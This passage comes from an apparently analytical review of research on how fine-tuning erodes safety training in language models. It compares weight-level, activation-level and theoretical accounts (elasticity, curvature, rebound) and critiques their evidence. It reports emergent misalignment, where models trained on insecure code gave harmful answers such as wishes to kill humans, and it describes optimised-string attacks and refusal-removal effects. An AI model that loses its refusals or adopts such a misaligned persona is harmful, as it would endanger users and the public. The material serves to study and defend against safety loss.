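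*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a repair that seems to support the same conclusion. It compared the losses of a repaired Qwen2.5-7B and the aligned original on individual harmful examples, and found a correlation of 0.996 after three steps of repair. The paper takes this as a sign that the original safety properties remain accessible after fine-tuning. But correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level, so it would still be 1 if every loss were two units higher in the repaired model than in the original. A close match after repair also doesn't show how much of the original safety properties remained before it.

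*When Safety Routing Breaks* supports its account more directly with measurements inside the network. It converted the vector after each layer into word probabilities and compared the probabilities of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. In the damaged Llama, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew sooner and ended higher. This is consistent with fine-tuning overriding refusal instead of deleting it.

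The study's evidence that the damage is in the final layer is less convincing. Replacing the damaged model's final-layer vector with the aligned model's, at the first position of the answer, restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal words. But this replacement would work almost as well even if all the damage were in layer 10, because the final vector includes what every earlier layer added, and only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after it.

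The study also reports that recorded refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in the last layer's MLP output matrix after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. This measures where further changes would affect refusal and doesn't identify where the loss of refusal came from. Yang, Tao and colleagues restored refusal without changing the last third of the network, which is difficult to reconcile with damage mainly in the final layer. They studied models trained with LoRA, mostly with harmful examples mixed in, while the sensitivity study used full fine-tuning on ordinary data, so both accounts could still be right for their own cases.

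### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

The weight-level repair in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* does not put any weight back to its aligned value either. It takes the difference between the aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, r, and strengthens the fine-tuned model's output along it:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

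Here W̃ is the part of the matrix W that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength. The added term is large when a prompt produces outputs similar to those of harmful prompts and should be small otherwise.

A preliminary test, which used the whole of W in place of W̃, compared layers as well as directions, because fine-tuning can change the layer at which the refusal direction is easiest to extract. In a version of Llama-2-7b-chat trained on medical data, an attack that appends an optimised string to the request had a success score of 31 before the repair. Adding the aligned model's refusal direction at the layer identified in the fine-tuned model reduced the score to 4, while adding it at the layer identified in the aligned model reduced it only to 20. The fine-tuned model's own direction was less effective, with scores of 25 and 27.

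The layers above the repair therefore still respond to the aligned model's refusal direction, which is consistent with fine-tuning having weakened the signal but left the later steps working. However, this model is a poor test of lost refusal because it already refused every plain harmful request before the repair. The approach may also be less effective on models that fine-tuning has damaged more. When Lee and colleagues steered activations in Llama-3.1-8B after harmful fine-tuning, their best setting restored refusal to only 37%, compared with 92% in the aligned model.

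## Outputs and activations: does the damaged model resemble its base model

The best evidence that fine-tuning returns a model to an earlier state comes from outputs and activations. Much of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a chat model only on code with undisclosed security flaws also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Some of the trained models claimed that humans should be enslaved. Emergent misalignment is related to lost refusal, in which a model complies with harmful requests, but findings about one may not hold for the other.

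### One harmful answer in three models

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment and brings back the base model's behaviour, rather than teaching the model new malice. Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model: the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder, its aligned version, and the aligned version after training on insecure code, called the damaged model below.

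The first comparison uses a single question, which asks the model for one thing it wants, and a single answer, a wish to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The base and damaged models gave this answer similar probabilities. The aligned model gave it a much lower probability, and the gap widened as the answer became more unethical. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned model strongly favoured continuations such as "help" and "provide". The base and damaged models spread their probability over more words, including "control" and "erase".

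One answer is too little to support a general claim, but the paper's appendix gives averages over 400 examples from each of nine datasets, five of which are in the table. A log probability closer to zero means that the model gives the answer a higher probability, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The last two columns, calculated from Giordani's averages, show how much fine-tuning closed the gap between the aligned and base models.

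| Dataset | Log probability, aligned | Base | Damaged | Gap closed, log probability | Gap closed, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 | 147% | 31% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 | 127% | 25% |
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 | 157% | 29% |
| Toxic (compliance with harmful requests) | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 | 110% | 32% |
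| Toxic QA (the same, more extreme) | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 | 90% | 44% |

The damaged model resembles the base model on both ordinary and harmful answers. The aligned model gives a lower probability than the base model to both correct answers about watermelon seeds and instructions for fraud. Giordani acknowledges that the results show no significant difference between the two kinds of data. A higher probability for a harmful answer is therefore weak evidence of lost safety, because the same change appears for harmless answers.

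The two measures also give different results for how far the damaged model has moved. By log probability, it went past the base model on eight of the nine datasets. By entropy, it covered only 25% to 44% of the distance from the aligned model to the base model on all nine, so it stayed closer to the aligned model. A model that was reverting to its base model should approach it on both measures.

A more mundane explanation also fits both columns. Chat training makes a model assign high probability to its own style of answer, and so lower probability to text from any other source. Further training on other people's text would weaken that preference without making the model as uncertain as a base model. Giordani's comparison doesn't include a model trained on secure code, which would have tested this explanation.

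The behavioural evidence also lacks a direct comparison with the base model. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o and found that the resulting model was chattier and wrote more like a human. When a user who said she was Muslim asked about God, it answered "As a Muslim, I", as if continuing her text. Sometimes it produced nothing. The unmodified GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the new answers as much more likely to come from a human. The authors interpret this as a partial return to a plain text predictor, but they could compare the model only with the finished chat model because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model. They also list results that don't fit this interpretation, such as a model trained on secure code that became less coherent without becoming misaligned.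 In a comment, one of the original emergent misalignment researchers asks whether the insecure-code model resembles a base model more than the control models do, which would be a more informative comparison.

### Where the activations diverge

Giordani also compared activations layer by layer. At each layer, the "alignment direction" is the difference between two averages:

v = average activation of the aligned model − average activation of the base model

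Both averages cover the first 64 tokens of the answers in the insecure-code dataset. Projecting the activations of the base, aligned and damaged models onto v places each model on a line. The damaged model stays near the aligned model in the early layers, then moves towards the base model from about layer 30 of 64. Giordani considers this shift the strongest evidence for erosion.

The projection measures position along only one line, so a damaged model could match the base model on that line and still be far from it in the full space. Like the alignment update, the line also includes everything else that instruction training changed. When Giordani repeated the calculation on ordinary code and factual questions, the damaged model followed a similar path. Giordani interprets this as a sign that the erosion is general, but it could equally mean that the line measures something broader than safety.

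The paper comes closest to examining the weights when it compares gradients, the directions in which single examples would push them. Giordani used 400 insecure-code examples and 400 "educational" ones, in which the answers are the same but the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting flawed code. Betley and colleagues had found that training on the educational version does not cause broad misalignment. After subtracting the average gradient from each one, Giordani found that gradients from the two sets were often perpendicular or opposed.

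The subtraction itself can produce that opposition. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Giordani calls the gradient evidence suggestive. Testing for a reset would require comparing the gradients with W0 − WA, the step from the aligned weights to the base weights. The paper repeats the analysis on the base model but does not make this comparison.

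### Deep drift in guard models

The largest changes were deeper still in a study of guard models, which flag harmful requests, usually before another model answers. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, using rank-8 LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices. At several depths, they found a set of directions meant to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along them. The drift was concentrated in the last 35% of the network.

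This does not necessarily contradict the middle-layer accounts, because Hossain and colleagues measured nothing before roughly the halfway point. In WildGuard, one of the three, the shallowest layer they probed was layer 20 of 32, so their measurements exclude a band such as layers 6 to 14. A change to earlier layers can also cause a larger drift in later ones, even when the later weights stay the same.

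The drift isn't evidence of a return to a base model either, because Hossain and colleagues measured distance only from the original guard, not from a pretrained ancestor. Granite Guardian, their most dramatic case, doesn't look like a base model. Before fine-tuning it refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts. Afterwards all 20 of its answers were ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying. Its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts became identical at the last layer, whereas the base models that Lee and colleagues probed separated the two kinds of prompt well. Its similarity to the original guard fell to exactly zero on both measures that Hossain and colleagues used. Activations recorded as all zeros would produce this whole pattern, so a numerical fault is a possible cause.

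Refusals changed in opposite directions in the other two guards. WildGuard's fell from seven to one, while a score for how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. Hossain and colleagues infer that fine-tuning disrupted the decision based on the representation rather than the representation itself, which would be closer to a bypass than to a reset. LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one to three. Changes of this size are hard to interpret with 20 prompts scored by keyword search. LlamaGuard normally prints a label such as "unsafe" instead of an apology, which may be why the search classed 18 of its original 20 answers as ambiguous.

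### Training on secure code moves the model back too

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran the control that Giordani's comparison lacked. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B chat model on 6,000 pieces of insecure or secure code, either with rank-32 LoRA or by updating all the weights. For each of the four resulting models, they computed the cosine between the activation change from this training and the change from the base model to the aligned model. A negative cosine means the model moved back towards base.

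All four cosines lay between −0.75 and −0.80. Training on harmless code moved the activations towards the base model much as training on insecure code did. Yet only LoRA training on insecure code produced noticeable misalignment, which appeared in 3.4% of answers to eight open questions, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. In these models, a large drift towards the base model was not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

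The misaligned model differed from the others by a small movement along another direction, which Drake and Eberstadt call the misalignment persona. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. The cosine with it was +0.11 for the misaligned chat model, about zero after LoRA training on secure code, and negative after full fine-tuning. The positive value is not fully independent evidence, because the direction came from LoRA models that had become misaligned. However, the persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction between the base and aligned models.

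Other results also count against erosion as the whole explanation. Drake and Eberstadt trained the base model, which has no later alignment to lose, on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time, about 1.4 percentage points more than with secure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also report emergent misalignment in models without safety training, and find that a "toxic persona" feature controls it most strongly.

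These results suggest that the drift is real and common, and they don't rule out a return to base as a cause of lost refusal, which Drake and Eberstadt did not measure. Some of the drift may come from their training format, a plain-text template without the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. Training a chat model to answer in that format could make it more like a text predictor, regardless of the content of the training data.

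The cosines also need a stricter baseline than zero, because both steps share an endpoint, the aligned model. Suppose each model has one feature the others lack, so the activations are (1, 0, 0) for the base model, (0, 1, 0) for the aligned model and (0, 0, 1) for the fine-tuned model. The step from aligned to base is (1, −1, 0), and the step from aligned to fine-tuned is (0, −1, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, or −0.5 with Drake and Eberstadt's sign, yet the fine-tuned model is as far from the base model as the aligned model was. The cosine counts the loss of an aligned-model feature as movement towards base, even if an unrelated feature replaces it. Values of −0.75 to −0.80 are more negative than −0.5, so the activations probably did move towards the base model, not just away from the aligned one.

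### A pull that appears after one update

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* proposes a general hypothesis that long early phases of training create dominant patterns of behaviour, and that later phases, such as alignment, shift the model only shallowly away from them. Under this hypothesis, further training tends to move the model back towards those patterns, even when the training data is harmless. A theorem on the "elasticity" of language models leads to a similar prediction.

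To test this, the paper uses a reversion direction, v_rev, which points in activation space from the current model towards a "witness", a stand-in for the earlier dominant state. The training history determines this direction, so it does not depend on the new fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the cosine between the activation change and v_rev rose from 0.429 after the first update to 0.647 by step 20, then levelled off and was 0.648 by step 100.

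One update moves a model very little, so a cosine of 0.429 at that point is compatible with almost no return to the base model. A cosine of 0.648 means that less than half of the squared length of the change, about 42%, lay along v_rev.

All 24 measurements, taken across several runs and steps, exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but this is an easy test to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for instance, a cosine of 0.04 would pass. Activations in language models vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated changes can look alike. For example, Drake and Eberstadt report that the persona directions from financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 once they rescaled the space to even out this variation. A stronger test of v_rev would use the same rescaling, or compare v_rev with directions between other pairs of trained models.

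The intervention is better evidence that movement along v_rev contributed to the harm. Blocking that movement during fine-tuning reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the task. But the block also pushed the model away from the earlier state, giving a final cosine of −0.211, and some of the benefit may come from that push. An equally strong block along another high-variance direction would help show how much of the benefit depends on v_rev in particular.

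The paper's result supports a causal role for a partial return of activations toward those of the base model. The paper does not claim that v_rev is the only safety direction or that its experiments observe the dominant state directly.

### Two weights, one activation

In the earlier three-weight model, an overwrite gave the base model's activation without its weights. A model with two weights and two inputs shows how such a match can depend on the prompts tested. Let the activation be

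h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose that the two inputs are equal in every prompt the researcher tests. Both base weights are 1, and safety training lowers w₁ to 0. Fine-tuning then brings the activation back to its base value in one of three ways.

| Model | w₁ | w₂ | h when both inputs are 1 | h when only x₁ is 1 | h when only x₂ is 1 | Reset coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
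| Aligned | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned by restoring w₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned by raising w₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned by gradient descent | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

All three fine-tuned models match the base model perfectly on the tested prompts, but only the first has returned to the base model's weights. Prompts in which the inputs differ would distinguish the other two from the base model, so a match across many varied prompts is better evidence than a match on one. Even then, a match can't prove that a real network has returned to its base weights, because a network with different weights may match the base model on every input, as in the three-weight model.

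Both weights affect h equally, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount and ends halfway. The gap between how far the activation returns and how far the weights return grows with more inputs. If a thousand inputs always rise and fall together and safety training changed the weight on only one of them, gradient descent would spread the repair over all thousand weights. The activation would return completely, but the reset coefficient would be 0.001 and the cosine between the two weight updates would be about −0.03.

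This could explain why activations return strongly toward the base model even though Yang and colleagues measured a near-zero weight cosine in Llama-2, but the two results come from different models and data and may not conflict. Safety training also works by gradient descent and would spread its changes over many weights. The mismatch between weights and activations arises only to the extent that safety training and later fine-tuning use different inputs, which is likely when one uses harmful requests and the other uses code or everyday instructions.

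Constraining a model's activations during fine-tuning can have a very different effect from constraining its weight updates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the weight gradient only cut it to 26.6%. One likely reason is that changes in earlier layers alter a matrix's input, so it can still produce output along the persona directions even if its own update avoids them.

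## Theories of why fine-tuning undoes safety training

The main theories attribute the loss of refusal to the sizes of the training datasets, the curvature of the training loss, or the variety of a model's refusals. Related work looks for the training examples that do the most damage. The base weights, W0, do not appear in the main results of any of the three theories, so none directly predicts that fine-tuning returns weights to their base values.

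### Elasticity and dataset size

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a compression program. A model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits, so lowering the training loss is equivalent to shortening the compressed training data. They represent each dataset as a tree of token sequences and assume that a model of limited size can learn the tree only down to a certain depth.

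Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the smaller alignment dataset and D₃ a still smaller fine-tuning dataset. D₁ is k times the size of D₂, with k much greater than 1, and D₃ is l times the size of D₂, with l much less than 1. The theorem is:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". As the fine-tuning dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

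Suppose there are 1,000,000 pretraining examples and 1,000 alignment examples, and the model has minimised its total loss on both. Near a minimum, a small change to the weights leaves the total almost unchanged. If the change raises the average loss on the alignment examples by 0.1, their total rises by 100, so the total for the pretraining examples must fall by about 100, or 0.0001 per example. The loss per example changes a thousand times as much for the alignment examples because there are a thousandth as many of them.

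In this example the two losses move in opposite directions, whereas in the theorem the model compresses both datasets worse. The changes in loss still differ by a factor of k, but their direction depends on the new data. Ten extra refusals would lower the average alignment loss a thousand times as much as they raised the average pretraining loss. Dataset size can therefore explain why alignment is easy to change, but not why fine-tuning should weaken it.

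The main objection is that the theorem describes a model trained jointly on all three datasets, whereas developers train in sequence. A model that weighted every example equally would hardly ever refuse, because so little of the data would be alignment data. After sequential training, the model should be near a minimum of the alignment loss, where a small change to the weights barely raises that loss. The best reply is that Ji and colleagues trained their models in sequence and still found reversals. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which they name as its main theoretical limitation.

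### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested "resistance", a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on Alpaca, TruthfulQA and safety data from BeaverTails, saving three checkpoints from each run. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. The later checkpoint had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

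The consistency is striking, but the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are. If earlier checkpoints produced more uniform answers, any model would learn them more easily. All three checkpoints had also undergone some fine-tuning, so the experiment measures a return to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model.

The second set of experiments tested for "rebound", meaning that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained distribution. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in the larger ones. It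 was also steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, among those trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

Training on unsafe answers should make a model less safe under any theory, so these curves do not isolate a pull back toward the pretrained model. Larger and better-trained models may also learn new examples faster. In a variant with film reviews, Ji and colleagues trained first on negative reviews and then on positive ones, and found the same pattern. Recent training seems easy to reverse whether or not it was safety training.

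Elasticity does not predict how individual weights change, because compression depends only on the model's outputs. In the earlier three-weight model, the reset, the overwrite and the bypass all produced the base model's output, so all three would count as a rebound. The near-zero weight cosine in Llama-2 is therefore not evidence against elasticity, but elasticity also gives no reason to think that fine-tuning resets the weights.

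### How an update can bend into sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken safety training even if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. An update for such a task should mostly miss those directions at first, but according to the paper, an update that starts out perpendicular to them may not stay that way.

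They assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal safe answers exactly. The cost of a small weight change Δ, measured as the drop in the average log probability of those answers, is then:

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the answer probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that F is large in only a few "sensitive" directions.

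Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After training for a time t in very small gradient steps, the weights have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

If g has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and the second term, Hg, may have a component in those directions. Movement along them then grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so the loss grows with t⁴.

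For example, let x be a weight with no effect on safety and y a sensitive weight, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy and the safety loss is 500y². The first gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1, 0), so training initially changes only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the fine-tuning loss.

| Training time | x | y | Cosine of the update with the sensitive direction | Safety loss |
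|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.19 | 3.3 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16, while the cosine between the fine-tuning update and the sensitive directions stays fairly small. Fine-tuning can therefore seriously damage safety even when this cosine is low, and a cosine of zero at the first step doesn't guarantee anything about later steps. The cosines reported for Llama-2 measure something slightly different, because they compare fine-tuning with the alignment update, which may not lie along the sensitive directions.

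The example also helps explain why freezing can fail. Removing the sensitive part of the first gradient would change nothing, because that part is already zero, but holding y fixed throughout would work. In a real network, a sensitive direction usually combines many weights, so freezing a few scattered ones leaves most of the direction trainable. The sensitive directions can also rotate as other weights change, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that refusal broke in later layers when they froze the earlier ones. However, the theorem covers only unrestricted gradient descent, so it does not prove that a defence must fail if it removes the sensitive part of every update.

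### Testing the curvature theory

Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of F fell steeply, as the theory requires. But if each answer contributed only one gradient, F could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, no matter how many directions the real model is sensitive to.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each finished update. With full fine-tuning, this score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones, but it failed on 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had picked for damaging safety. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Because the score measures only where an update ended, it can't show whether curvature caused the update to end there.

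Testing the theory requires measuring γ, the strength of the bend. The researchers did not measure it, and say that doing so still takes too much computation. Without γ, it is hard to assess their claim that the loss of safety is inevitable when their conditions hold. Training on 100 GSM8K maths problems with LoRA raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, but the score of Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. Llama may not have met the theory's conditions, but nobody has checked this.

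The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the guaranteed damage can be negative. A repair looks possible if F is exactly zero along the first gradient, because the safety loss can't be negative and the t³ term would then have to vanish. But other terms of order t⁴ would remain and could cancel the effect of the bend.

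The curvature mechanism matters mainly for benign fine-tuning. When fine-tuning trains the model to comply with harmful requests, the first gradient probably already points into the sensitive directions, so the damage grows with the square of training time even without curvature.

### Narrow refusals and the rebound force

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how one step of supervised training changes S, the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token and training on one token leaves the raw scores of the others unchanged. A step with learning rate η then changes S by approximately

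ΔS = η S(1 − S) [(a − b) · p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

The vector p is the distribution of answers in the training data. The vector a is the model's distribution over answers given that the answer is aligned, and b is its distribution given that the answer is non-aligned. Huang and colleagues call the term with p the driving force and the other two terms the rebound force.

The sum Σaᵢ² measures "posterior narrowness". It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same way and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten refusals. Suppose S is 0.9 and the non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. With one fixed refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With ten equally likely refusals, it is only −0.08. The full theory extends this to longer answers and adds a "kernel", which describes how training in one context changes the scores in another. The theory assumes the relative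 structure of this kernel stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

Both forces are parts of the same gradient, so the word "force" can mislead. If the training data matched the model's own answers exactly, the two would cancel and S would not change. The rebound force pushes S down when the aligned terms dominate and up when the non-aligned terms do, regardless of how the base model behaved, so it does not point towards the base model.

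### What the rebound experiments found

Huang and colleagues briefly instruction-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B models on Alpaca. They then trained all the weights on 8,192 safe answers to BeaverTails prompts, followed by unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. In a parallel experiment, a few steps of benign training removed most emergent misalignment, so the reversal worked in both directions.

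One experiment tested the effect of narrow safety training with four sets of refusals for the HEx-PHI prompts: one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by Qwen3-8B, and those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Starting from the same safety level, models trained on narrower sets lost safety faster. This happened when they were fine-tuned on unsafe answers and also on ordinary Alpaca data, which should exert little driving force of its own.

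These results fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. The four sets differ in length and content as well as variety, and the models were tested on the same HEx-PHI prompts used in training. Alpaca was not a neutral choice, because the models' initial training had included it. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in models of this size, and they describe the experiments as evidence of consistency with the theory.

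Reversing safety training can return a model's safety to its starting level without returning every weight to its starting value. In the first of three runs, Gemma's average log probability per token on the safe BeaverTails answers was −1.376 before safety training. After safety training and its reversal, it was −1.152 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 if it had lasted 1,024. It stayed above the original value in every run and on all four tasks tested. If every weight had returned to its starting value, the log probability would have returned to its original value too.

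Part of the increase could have come from the unsafe training, which used prompts from the same dataset. Training a model only on the unsafe answers would have shown how much. The increase with longer safe training suggests that some of the safe training survived. Longer safe training also made the models relearn safe behaviour faster, which Huang and colleagues call rehearsal priming. Elasticity is compatible with some effects of safe training surviving, but does not explain them.

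The main objection to the theory is that it covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and that the "aligned" models in its experiments had far less safety training than commercial chat models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these limits but say that some of their intermediate results do not depend on supervised training and could be extended to methods such as DPO.

### Examples with large gradients

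Some training examples damage alignment more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ranked examples from Dolly by gradient size, which measures how strongly each example would change the aligned model. They then trained on 3,000 examples with large gradients, 3,000 with moderate gradients or 3,000 chosen at random. The KL divergences in the table measure how far the fine-tuned models' outputs are from those of the pretrained and aligned models, with 0 meaning identical.

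| Model | Examples | Attack success | KL divergence, pretrained | KL divergence, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

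In both models, fine-tuning on the examples with large gradients damaged safety the most and left the outputs closest to the pretrained model's. Even so, Llama's outputs stayed much closer to the aligned model's than to the pretrained model's. Bach and colleagues interpret the pattern as elastic reversion, and they take large gradients to mark where safety training had changed the model most.

The paper's own check of the data suggests a simpler cause. Answers in the large-gradient group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate group, and many came from classification or short question-answering tasks. A chat model that tends to give long answers assigns short ones a low probability, which produces a large gradient. Training on these short answers could weaken the chat style, and refusals with it, without specifically targeting safety.

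Bach and colleagues argue that the choice of training examples affects safety more than the size of the training steps. In a longer test on four tasks in sequence, limiting gradient size lowered Qwen's attack success only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while training on examples with moderate gradients lowered it to 10.2%. Training on a random selection of examples gave 31.1%, so less training doesn't explain the benefit. But the gradient limit is a weak comparison, because the AdamW optimiser already rescales its steps.

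They also tested whether fine-tuning pushes the weights back toward their base values, by computing the cosine between each example's gradient and W0 − WA, the base weights minus the aligned weights. Over all the weights, the cosine was only about 0.006. They then repeated the measurement on only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each chosen part of the network. In Qwen's final layer, the cosine for the attention value matrix was 0.119 for large-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones. In the middle layers, it was close to zero regardless of gradient size.

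Bach and colleagues present this as tentative support for reversion, but under the paper's definitions a positive cosine means a step away from W0, because training moves weights against the gradient. They may have computed the values from the negative gradient, which would make the sign favour reversion, though they don't mention doing so. Even then, the effect is small and confined to the final layer.

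### What the theories imply for the weights

| Theory | Implication for the weights | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | None, as long as the outputs revert | More pretraining data does not make reversal faster in otherwise similar models |
| Curvature | Movement along sensitive directions, in either sense | Measured values of γ do not predict which benign tasks do damage |
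| Rebound force | Depends on how the old and new training data interact | Varied refusals disappear as fast as narrow ones of the same length |
| Reversion through large gradients | Movement towards W0, mainly in the final layer | The reset coefficient there is zero or negative after training on large-gradient examples |

Only the last account predicts a reset. The curvature theory is compatible with a bypass, because its sensitive directions include any weight that affects the safe answers, not just the safety-critical weights that pruning finds. In the three-weight model, the output at the aligned values changes fastest along the direction (3, 3, 1). The reset, the overwrite and the bypass each move the weights the same distance along it, about 0.69. F also gives the same result for a step and its reverse, so it can't distinguish a return to the base weights from an equal step away from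 them.

In both the curvature and rebound theories, gradient training changes the weights in whatever directions fit the new examples. This would move the weights back towards their base-model values only to the extent that safety training had used the same directions, so a mixture of reset and overwriting seems more likely than a reset alone.

SPA trains only the weights with the least estimated effect on safety, and it preserved refusal better than training a random set of the same size. The curvature theory can explain this because SPA keeps most of the weight changes out of the sensitive directions. The rebound theory could explain it only through its kernel, which depends on which weights are free to change. Elasticity can't explain it because it doesn't distinguish between sets of weights.
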